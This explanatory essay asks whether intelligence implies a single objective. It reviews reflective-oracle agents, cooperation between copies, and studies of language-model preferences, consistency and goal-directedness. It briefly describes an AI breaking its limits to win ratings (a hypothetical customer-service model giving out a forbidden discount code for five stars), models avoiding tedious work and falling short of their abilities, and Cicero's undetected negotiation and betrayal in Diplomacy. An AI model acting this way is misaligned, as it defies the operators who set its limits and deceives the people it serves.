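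Fallenstein and colleagues let the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. For the liar program, it answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 50%, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. They proved that an oracle can answer every such question about every such program without contradicting itself.

Ann and Ben can now use the oracle to play matching pennies. She asks whether he is more than 50% likely to show heads, and shows heads if the answer is yes. He asks the same about her, and shows tails if the answer is yes. If he were more than 50% likely to show heads, she would certainly show heads, so he would certainly show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming he is less than 50% likely to show heads also leads to a contradiction. The only consistent possibility is that both show heads exactly half the time, which is the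 game's Nash equilibrium, so neither gains from predicting the other's odds perfectly.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, applied this to learning agents. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take as the list of hypotheses every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce.
2. Show that a program with access to the oracle can also compute the best policy for an agent that uses this list.
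3. An environment that contains other agents of this kind is then itself something that a program with the oracle can produce, so it is on the list.

Any agent that uses the list therefore has a grain of truth, even when it faces agents as powerful as itself.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Leike and colleagues' agents still treat their own choices as separate from the world they are predicting. Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, drop this separation. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy as well as everything around it. Such an agent learns which universe it is likely to be in from its own actions as well as from what it sees.

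Suppose Ann is about to play a game with Ben in which each must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. She considers four universes.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 40% | 10% |
| Ann defects | 10% | 40% |

Before she chooses, she thinks Ben is 50% likely to cooperate. If she cooperates, she can rule out the bottom row, and the chance that he cooperates becomes 40/50, or 80%. If she defects, it becomes 20%. Her choice gives her evidence about Ben without affecting him, just as a woman who can't resist a second slice of cake learns something about her identical twin.

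Meulemans and colleagues call the reason for such a link functional similarity. Two agents may have a common origin, as relatives do and as copies of one AI model do, or they may have found the same solution to the same problem independently. For a universe made up of policy π and environment ν, they measure the similarity as

S = log [ w(π and ν together) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

where w is the agent's prior probability. In the universe where Ann and Ben both cooperate, this is log₂(0.4/(0.5 × 0.5)), or about 0.68 bits. If Ann thought that her policy and Ben's were unrelated, all four universes would have a probability of 25%, S would be 0, and she would behave like an ordinary agent.

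### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Let p be the chance that the two choices match, and suppose it is the same whichever choice Ann makes. If she takes her choice as evidence, then

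- cooperating is worth 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- defecting is worth 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means when p is greater than 5/7.

| Chance of a matching choice | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 71.4% (5/7) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Ann cooperates given the beliefs in the previous table. The last row is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent knowingly plays against an exact copy of itself.

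Agents usually won't have proof that they are playing against a copy, but Meulemans and colleagues show how two identical agents could come to believe it. Their agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts by giving a probability α to the hypothesis that the other is a copy, and the rest to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it believes the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

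Suppose α is 10%, and that in each of the first few rounds, half of the policies that have always defected so far would defect again. The agents begin by defecting. A copy is certain to defect too, while an unrelated player has an even chance of defecting. Each round in which both defect therefore doubles the odds that the other player is a copy. This probability is 47% after three rounds and 64% after four. The agents cooperate from the fifth round onward.

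The outcome depends on the prior. In general, the agents learn to cooperate only if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is the prior probability that a policy from the pool defects for ever against a defector. If m is 20%, then α must be more than 1/6, and agents that start below that will defect for ever.

Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to defend a large α. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, because the same program serves for both. But this compares only two universes. There are vastly more ways for two agents to differ than to be identical, so the universes with different agents might together outweigh the ones with copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove only that if an agent weights universes by simplicity, its beliefs about itself and about its surroundings are always linked to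 some extent, and that for some policies and environments the link is arbitrarily strong. This doesn't guarantee a link strong enough for cooperation in any particular game.

### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium to describe where such agents end up. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best it can choose, given what a different choice would indicate about the others. A player in a Nash equilibrium holds everyone else's policies fixed when she considers a different move, whereas a player in an embedded equilibrium who faces a copy of herself may conclude that if she defected, the copy would too. Mutual cooperation between copies is therefore an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

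There is also a subjective version, in which each agent does what is best by its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games, agents that have a grain of truth and rule nothing out get closer and closer to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the agents also start with the same beliefs, their play approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. And if they think their policies are unrelated, they do what Kalai and Lehrer's players did. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents with a reflective oracle can meet the conditions. They also construct a different kind of oracle, which answers questions about the forecasts of a predictor that uses that same oracle.

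The weak point is what the agents believe about actions they never take. Two copies that always cooperate never find out what would have happened if one of them had defected, so no experience can contradict their belief that the other would have defected too. In repeated games, these untested beliefs do limited damage because players know their own payoffs. In more general settings, where agents have to learn what brings reward, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs, so reaching one doesn't guarantee that the agents do well. A man who is sure that a new route to work would end in disaster will never try it, so he will never learn that it is quicker. An agent that predicts itself can have a worse version of this problem, because it may take a change in its own habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

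### The causal objection

Many philosophers think Ann should defect even against a perfect copy. According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action only by what it causes. Ann's choice doesn't cause Ben's, and whether he cooperates or defects, she gets more by defecting. David Lewis, who wrote about the dilemma in 1979, held this view.

Taking one's choices as evidence can look foolish. Suppose a gene gives people both a love of coffee and migraines, while coffee itself is harmless. If a woman learned that she was about to refuse a cup, it would be good news about her genes. But refusing it wouldn't prevent her migraines, so she might as well drink it.

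Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is correct for an agent that is separate from the system it models. An engineer who adjusts a valve intervenes from outside, and she learns nothing about the pipes from her decision. But an agent that is part of the world it models can't intervene from outside, because its deliberation is one of the events in that world. If it ignores what it can learn from its own choices, it will predict less accurately and get less reward.

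The part about reward is true in the twin dilemma, where two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. The part about accuracy is less convincing, because a causal decision theorist can also predict that her copy will do whatever she does. She only denies that this is a reason to cooperate, and she will say that the situation happens to reward people who reason badly. So the theorems show what agents of this kind will do, but not whether they are right to do it.

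Functional decision theory, a rival proposal from AI safety researchers, also recommends cooperating with a copy. An agent following it considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer everywhere that procedure runs. If the procedure is a deterministic program, the agent has to consider what would follow if a calculation had a different result from its actual one, and nobody has yet given a satisfactory mathematical account of that reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues get a similar result without needing such an account, because their agent is uncertain about which program it is.

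### What real agents can do

No computer can run these ideal agents. Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though the program may never be able to tell that they have. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach and includes an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Every agent also has to consult the same oracle, which in effect provides a consistent set of predictions for all of them, worked out in advance, whereas strangers at a bar have no such shared source.

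Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how much harm this would do. They also prove that an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead may never find its best policy, even if it has a grain of truth.

They do see a use for level-k reasoning. Working through "she thinks that I think" gives a player no new information, so it wouldn't help an ideal predictor, but a limited one may predict more accurately by doing a few steps explicitly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that language models do something cruder, recognising the type of game and staying at one level throughout, while people change level as they play.

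Programs can also be good at mutual modelling without solving the regress. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) describes Cicero, a program that beat expert players at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another. Cicero used the board position and what its opponents had said to predict what they would do, and chose its own moves and messages accordingly. Its human opponents didn't realise it was a program.

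### The boundary goes, the objective stays

Meulemans and colleagues' agents all maximise reward, as ordinary reinforcement learners are supposed to. An agent that cooperates with its copy does so because it expects a reward of 3 instead of 1, and it would defect if it expected more from defecting. Mutual modelling is therefore no argument against the idea that an intelligent agent has a single objective.

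The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself, undermines the assumption that a sharp boundary separates an agent from its environment. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence needs that boundary because it compares how different agents score in the same environment. That comparison makes no sense here, because replacing an agent that defects with one that cooperates also changes the copy, so the two agents face different environments. We could still score each agent against its own copy, but we would then be comparing how well they do in different environments.

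### Did other minds make primates clever?

Some animals may have such large brains because predicting other predictors is so demanding. This is the social brain hypothesis, and some researchers go further and say that intelligence is social prediction. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared dozens of groups of related primate species and found that primates with a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain), relative to the rest of the brain, tended to live in larger social groups. When he extended the trend to humans, he got a predicted group size of about 148, the source of the popular claim that a person can keep up about 150 relationships.

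The number is much less certain than its fame suggests. Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues recalculated it in 2021 with newer data and methods, and one of their analyses gave a range of 4 to 520.

The link between brains and groups is also in doubt. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues examined more than 140 primate species, allowing for body size and how closely the species were related. Diet predicted brain size better than group size or any other social measure they tried. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf-eaters of the same body size. Leaves are easy to find, but a monkey that lives on fruit has to remember when different trees bear ripe fruit and how to get at the food inside. Its problems resemble those of the squirrel in "Reward is enough".

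Dunbar and his supporters answer that fruit supplies the energy a large brain needs, so diet may have allowed big brains to evolve without being the reason they did. DeCasien and colleagues also measured whole brains, while Dunbar's figures were for the neocortex, so their study doesn't directly test his findings.

Harré and colleagues cite evidence that people's theory of mind, their ability to infer what others believe and want, predicts how well they perform as a group. This is evidence that the ability is useful today, but it could have evolved for another reason, or as a by-product of a brain that grew large for finding fruit. Group size is also a crude measure of how much animals need to model each other, since wildebeest can live in herds of thousands without needing to guess what the others are thinking.

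## Do AI systems behave as if they had one objective?

Engineers choose an objective when they train an AI system, whereas nobody chose one for a monkey's brain. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then usually train it further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that turn out to be correct. Each stage of training raises a single number, but that doesn't mean the finished model acts as if it were trying to raise that number or any other.

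### What training leaves behind

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on star ratings. Training strengthens whatever earned five stars, which could be a drive to get five stars, a habit of apologising politely, or a knack for imitating popular replies. All of these may do equally well in training, so the company can't tell from the ratings which one the model has learned. The difference appears when a customer offers five stars in return for a discount code that the model isn't supposed to give out. A model with a drive to get five stars has a reason to accept that a merely polite model lacks.

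A model can also act as if it had an objective that nobody trained it to pursue. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires only consistent preferences, which a model might learn from its training text.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a network becomes an optimiser. They trained networks of different sizes to copy each step of a simple program that moves downhill to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but as size increased, consistent error shrank faster than random error, so the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

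### Five hundred outcomes

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They typically asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. The newest models dated from 2024 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

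Mazeika and colleagues then looked for a single utility function that would predict each model's answers. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The predicted chance that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal curve's formula for turning a distance into a probability. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 2, a horse 1 and a job as a fry cook 0, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. The model should then choose

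- the kayak over the horse 84% of the time, since Φ(1/1) = 0.84
- the horse over the job 60% of the time, since Φ(1/4) = 0.60
- the kayak over the job 69% of the time, since Φ(2/4) = 0.69.

The fitted utilities predicted answers more accurately in models that were larger and did better on a standard exam. Circular preferences also became rarer. A model that answered at random would have a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models fewer than 1% of sets did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as an expected-utility maximiser would. Simple formulas could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and did so more successfully in larger models.

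This is substantial evidence for the descriptive claim, at least for answers to questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence about completeness, because the models had to choose. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference, and averaging the two orders made the utilities fit better. But a model that couldn't compare the outcomes might produce the same 50–50 split. To tell the difference, researchers would have to improve one outcome slightly, as philosophers do with the careers in medicine and music, and see whether the model then chose it reliably.

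One result even counts against GPT-4o having a single objective over time. When Mazeika and colleagues offered it $1,000 now or more money later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve closely and a constant discount rate poorly. If it applied the same curve at each later date, it would abandon its plans as Ainslie's impatient chooser does.

### When the wording changes

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. However, the correlation across 500 outcomes can be high even if a model's choices between outcomes with similar utilities change.

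Other researchers have found models less consistent. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking moral questions in several phrasings reveals inconsistencies that a single phrasing hides. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' answers to questionnaires changed with the language, question order and permitted answer format. It argues that the setting in which people use a model also changes its preferences.

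Prices allow a stricter test. If a model values a lamp at $50 when asked about the lamp alone, it should value an offer to buy the lamp for $40 at $10. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that no single stable utility in dollars could reproduce models' average judgments across question formats like these.

But Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found near-perfect transitivity and continuity when models chose between investments. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a mixture of the two patterns. Small changes in wording could swing a model between opposing views, so its values were better described as a spread of answers than as one fixed answer. However, the more advanced models had a stable core of values.

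### One ranking or several?

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistency in a model's choices as noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that a model may instead switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. They tested seven open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, both released in 2026. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

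GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If it switched between rankings from one answer to the next, its majority choices could form a cycle like this, just as a company board's can when its members rank the options differently.

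Chawla and colleagues estimated how many rankings each model was effectively using. A score of 1 means that one ranking accounts for everything.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Several rankings often predicted choices between new pairs better than a single ranking did, especially for moral dilemmas and half-lives. But the city results show that extra rankings don't necessarily reflect extra values. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its rankings of cities by size and 41st in its main one, and competing values presumably didn't cause that difference.

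Chawla and colleagues also argue that no single noisy ranking can explain the inconsistencies, but this claim is too strong. Their test requires that if a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it picks A over C at least as often as it picks A over B or B over C. The kayak example breaks this rule even though all three choices come from one ranking, since the kayak beats the horse 84% of the time but beats the job only 69% of the time. The rule holds if every outcome's utility fluctuates equally, but Mazeika and colleagues let the fluctuations differ. A cycle like GPT-OSS's is harder to reconcile with a single ranking, because under Mazeika and colleagues' formula the outcome with the higher average utility is always more likely to be picked.

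### Do models act on their rankings?

Answering "A" to a multiple-choice question has no consequences for a model, so a ranking based on such answers might have little to do with what the model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

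Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found no sign that models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They gave models the same tasks twice, saying once that success would bring about an outcome the model ranked high and once that it would bring about one it ranked low. Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised found the work no better when it was the high-ranked one. The models may not have believed the promise, but the result is a reason not to assume that a utility function fitted to a model's preferences describes what motivates it.

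*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, which had to start work on whichever task they chose. The newest were GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. When offered a short and a long version of the same task, models chose the short one more often if the task was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a stronger aversion to tedium.

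Developers want assistants that will do dull work, so it is hard to see why training would produce a dislike of it. Wang and colleagues infer that some preferences arise without anyone intending them, but they had no access to the models from before the later stages of training and couldn't trace the preferences to their source.

More capable models also had fewer circular preferences about which questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). Part of this correlation came from weaker models that tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, and the weaker result could be due to chance.

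### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A capable model that was pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues therefore asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that stays the same between attempts, and variance, the part that changes. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

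Suppose A is the right answer to a question with four options, and three models each answer it ten times. We can score each attempt by its squared distance from the right answer, which is 0 for a right attempt and 2 for a wrong one.

| Answers | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
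| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The last two models are equally accurate, but the second keeps making the same mistake and the third doesn't.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because when a model answered the same science question many times, its longer attempts were less consistent than its shorter ones, though about as accurate.

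Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo actions such as deleting a file and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause harm through something more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their results are evidence against the predictive claim that capable agents tend to become maximisers, but their measure makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 30 and a variance of 20, and a large one has 5 and 10. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 40% to 67%, even though the large model's answers vary less and are much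 closer to the target.

Random mistakes are also compatible with a single goal. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess when she doesn't know the answer, and may guess differently on another day. And the study mostly used tasks with known right answers, where Hägele and colleagues believed the training objective matched what the designers wanted. They expect consistent errors to dominate if developers train very capable models on the wrong objective.

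### How hard do models try?

A model that fails at a task may lack either the ability or the drive. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

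Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model reaches 17 cm, and tests of its separate skills suggest it could reach 18 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm over random picking out of a possible 3 cm. A model with weak skills can still score 1 if it does as well as those skills allow.

The models could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful builder would average several. Every model took more measurements when it only had to estimate a block's height than when it needed the estimate to build a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once.

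Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness among the models Everitt and colleagues tested in March and April 2025. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score measures a real property of the models. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better but still fell short of what it could do.

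These scores take into account only the goal in the prompt. A model may stop measuring because training has also taught it to be brief. It could then be maximising accuracy minus effort, like the people in Lieder and Griffiths's resource-rational account, and still score low.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that irrelevant cues that look like goals can distract an agent, though the agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult. The study also looked inside the model for information about the goal, which should help distinguish an agent that has lost track of its goal from one that can't reach it.

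### Voices in a transcript

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the result can read like an argument between several people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two such models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four signs of conversation in the transcripts: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, clashes between perspectives, and reconciliations.

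On the same problem and with a similar length of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. Gemini also divided the transcripts into voices. In a transcript about rewriting a sentence, it found seven, including one that kept objecting to words that added new ideas.

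To check this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual number. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini would count more than one speaker in a monologue.

Kim and colleagues then intervened in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. (One puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, whereas weakening the pattern reduced accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening the pattern made the model converse with itself more, but it also made the model check its work and backtrack more. Using a statistical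 analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute roughly a fifth of the gain to habits such as checking and backtracking.

In another experiment, researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more, although they hadn't rewarded this. Models that had first practised with dialogues reached about 38% accuracy after 40 steps of further training, compared with 28% for models that had practised with monologues about the same problems.

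Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the transcripts record a group or one mind imagining a group. A voice could count as a subagent if treating it as having aims helped us predict the transcript, and we can guess what the voice that dislikes new ideas will say about the next suggestion. But all the voices come from one network and read the same text. They also lose nothing when the model ignores them, unlike Bob, who goes hungry if he bargains with Alice over a cake and she gets it all.

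For now, it is safer to describe the voices as a "style of reasoning" than as subagents. A stronger case for subagents would need an experiment that changed one voice's aim and showed that the others adjusted. Even then, the voices would not be evidence against a single objective, because the conversation among them in Qwen-2.5-3B increased while the model was being trained on a single reward.

### A pool of services

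The researcher K. Eric Drexler thinks it is a mistake to look for one agent. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a limited task. Some of these services would develop new ones, so AI could improve quickly without any system rewriting itself.

His later essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, whose most recent examples date from January 2024, restates the case. We call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. People always combine the two, but developers can train a model, test it, and then deploy it without further learning. They can also run millions of copies and connect them to other models. Drexler calls this "a pool of resources, not a thing". He accepts that powerful agents are possible but expects them to have surprisingly little value, because other ways of organising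 AI are equally capable and easier to manage.

The agents in use in 2026 support part of this. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a task and combine the results. It would be hard to say which copy is "the AI", and the number of copies changes with the work. Like Drexler, Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single giant mind, but they expect a society of people and agents rather than the set of tools he describes.

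Drexler's low opinion of agents has held up less well. Evans and colleagues also describe OpenClaw, a platform for general-purpose agents that stay on a computer, and Moltbook, a popular social network where agents talk to one another. People evidently want agents that persist. An agent that keeps notes between jobs can also change its behaviour while its model stays fixed, which makes Drexler's distinction between learning and doing less clear.

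The models in the pool of resources also have habits of their own. When Wang and colleagues gave models some "free time" with a web browser and a command line, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used their tools more. These habits were mild, appeared in sessions of at most ten turns, and are far from the pursuit of one long-term goal, but they don't fit Drexler's account of AI services, which would have no use for free time.

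Drexler's main claim is that highly capable AI need not be an agent, so examples of AI agents can't refute it, however many there are. Whether the alternative is easier to manage depends on how people organise it. The team of coding agents that missed so many sepsis patients had divided its work into limited tasks, much as Drexler recommends. It did better once one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program.

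## What definitions of intelligence do without a single objective?

Researchers can test how well a language model solves problems without deciding what, if anything, it is trying to maximise. Several definitions of intelligence also leave out maximisation. Their supporters usually begin by criticising Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up the reward an agent would earn in every computable environment and gives simple environments more weight.

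### A score that depends on the programming language

The formula measures how simple an environment is by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and that length depends on the programming language. Computer scientists specify the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine hardly mattered. Any such machine can imitate any other given a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expected to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of a few bits can change which agent scores higher. In the earlier example, Agent B beat Agent A by 0.4625 to 0.425 because the environment that suited B took 1 bit to describe and the other took 3. With a machine that swaps the two lengths, A wins by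 0.575 to 0.1625.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can distort agents' scores almost without limit. One example is an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward for ever once it acts. On a machine that describes this environment very briefly, an agent that does nothing scores almost as much as any agent can. AIXI, the ideal agent for one machine, can also fail on another. If an environment with 99.9% of the weight gives zero reward for ever after AIXI's usual first action and full reward after any other, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while agents that start differently score at least 0.999.

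Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring short translations to and from a standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard.

Legg and Joel Veness had already conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that no reference machine is canonical and that the choice matters for limited agents. They argued that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score highly on any machine if they could practise on sample environments first. They also considered a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, for agents that have to work in the real world. Both answers are sensible, and the first is compatible with Leike and Hutter's theorems,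 which concern agents with no practice. But a test with our physics built in measures only fitness for worlds like ours, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale.

Prediction is less sensitive to the choice of machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an ideal predictor makes a limited number of mistakes about any sequence that a program can generate, and that changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. A forecaster finds out whether it rained whatever she predicted, so she can correct a bad starting assumption. But an agent may never correct a bad assumption about an action it doesn't try, as with the man who never tries a new route to work. This is a point in favour of definitions based on prediction.

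### One line for many abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to ranking minds on any single scale. A self-driving car can't make a legal chess move when shown a board, and a chess program can't find its way to city hall. To decide which is more intelligent, we would have to list every kind of task, give each a weight and combine the results. Equally plausible weighting schemes will give the same system very different scores.

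People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so we can infer something about a person's other abilities from a single score. AI systems don't necessarily share this pattern, so we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high IQ test score or from a bizarre mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that they lack intelligence.

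Legg and Hutter designed their formula to avoid arbitrary weights by taking them from the theory of computation rather than from any culture, but the weights still depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. An alternative without weights is to call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is more intelligent than another by this standard, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards what it does and punishes what the other does.

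A better defence of using a single score is that it can be useful without being the only reasonable one. For example, a decathlon has a winner even though its points table is a convention and good sprinters may throw badly.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's informal one, without the sum. It rules out a single scale for comparing agents, but an agent that maximises one quantity can still satisfy it.

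### Learning fast and making do

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differ from those it had already met. Suppose two programs with the same initial knowledge become equally good at a new game, one after 100 rounds and the other after a million. The first is more intelligent on this definition, although a test of their play would show no difference.

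Chen takes Chollet's definition to assume unlimited data and computing power. That seems to be a misreading, because a learner with unlimited practice doesn't need to be efficient. Chen's other objections are stronger. Children learn many things faster than adults, but we don't usually consider adults less intelligent. Learning curves can also cross. If one student learns the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slows down, while another starts slowly and overtakes her, which of them learns more efficiently depends on when we test them. Chollet narrows the choice of tasks by using human intelligence as the benchmark, but this makes the definition awkward to apply to anything very unlike a person.

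Pei Wang, another AI researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A doctor needs intelligence in this sense when her patient is getting worse and the test results aren't back. With every relevant fact and unlimited time, she could work out the best treatment without it. Adapting means making the best use of what the system has, whether or not it succeeds, and can include changing the environment.

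A story from Legg and Hutter shows why the result may matter less than the effort. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Whenever the player says yes, she gets the note. At the thirteenth note she says yes again, as any sensible player would, but this time the man shoots her. Her answer was intelligent despite the result. Legg and Hutter's formula allows for such bad luck by averaging over many environments, while Wang's definition doesn't require success.

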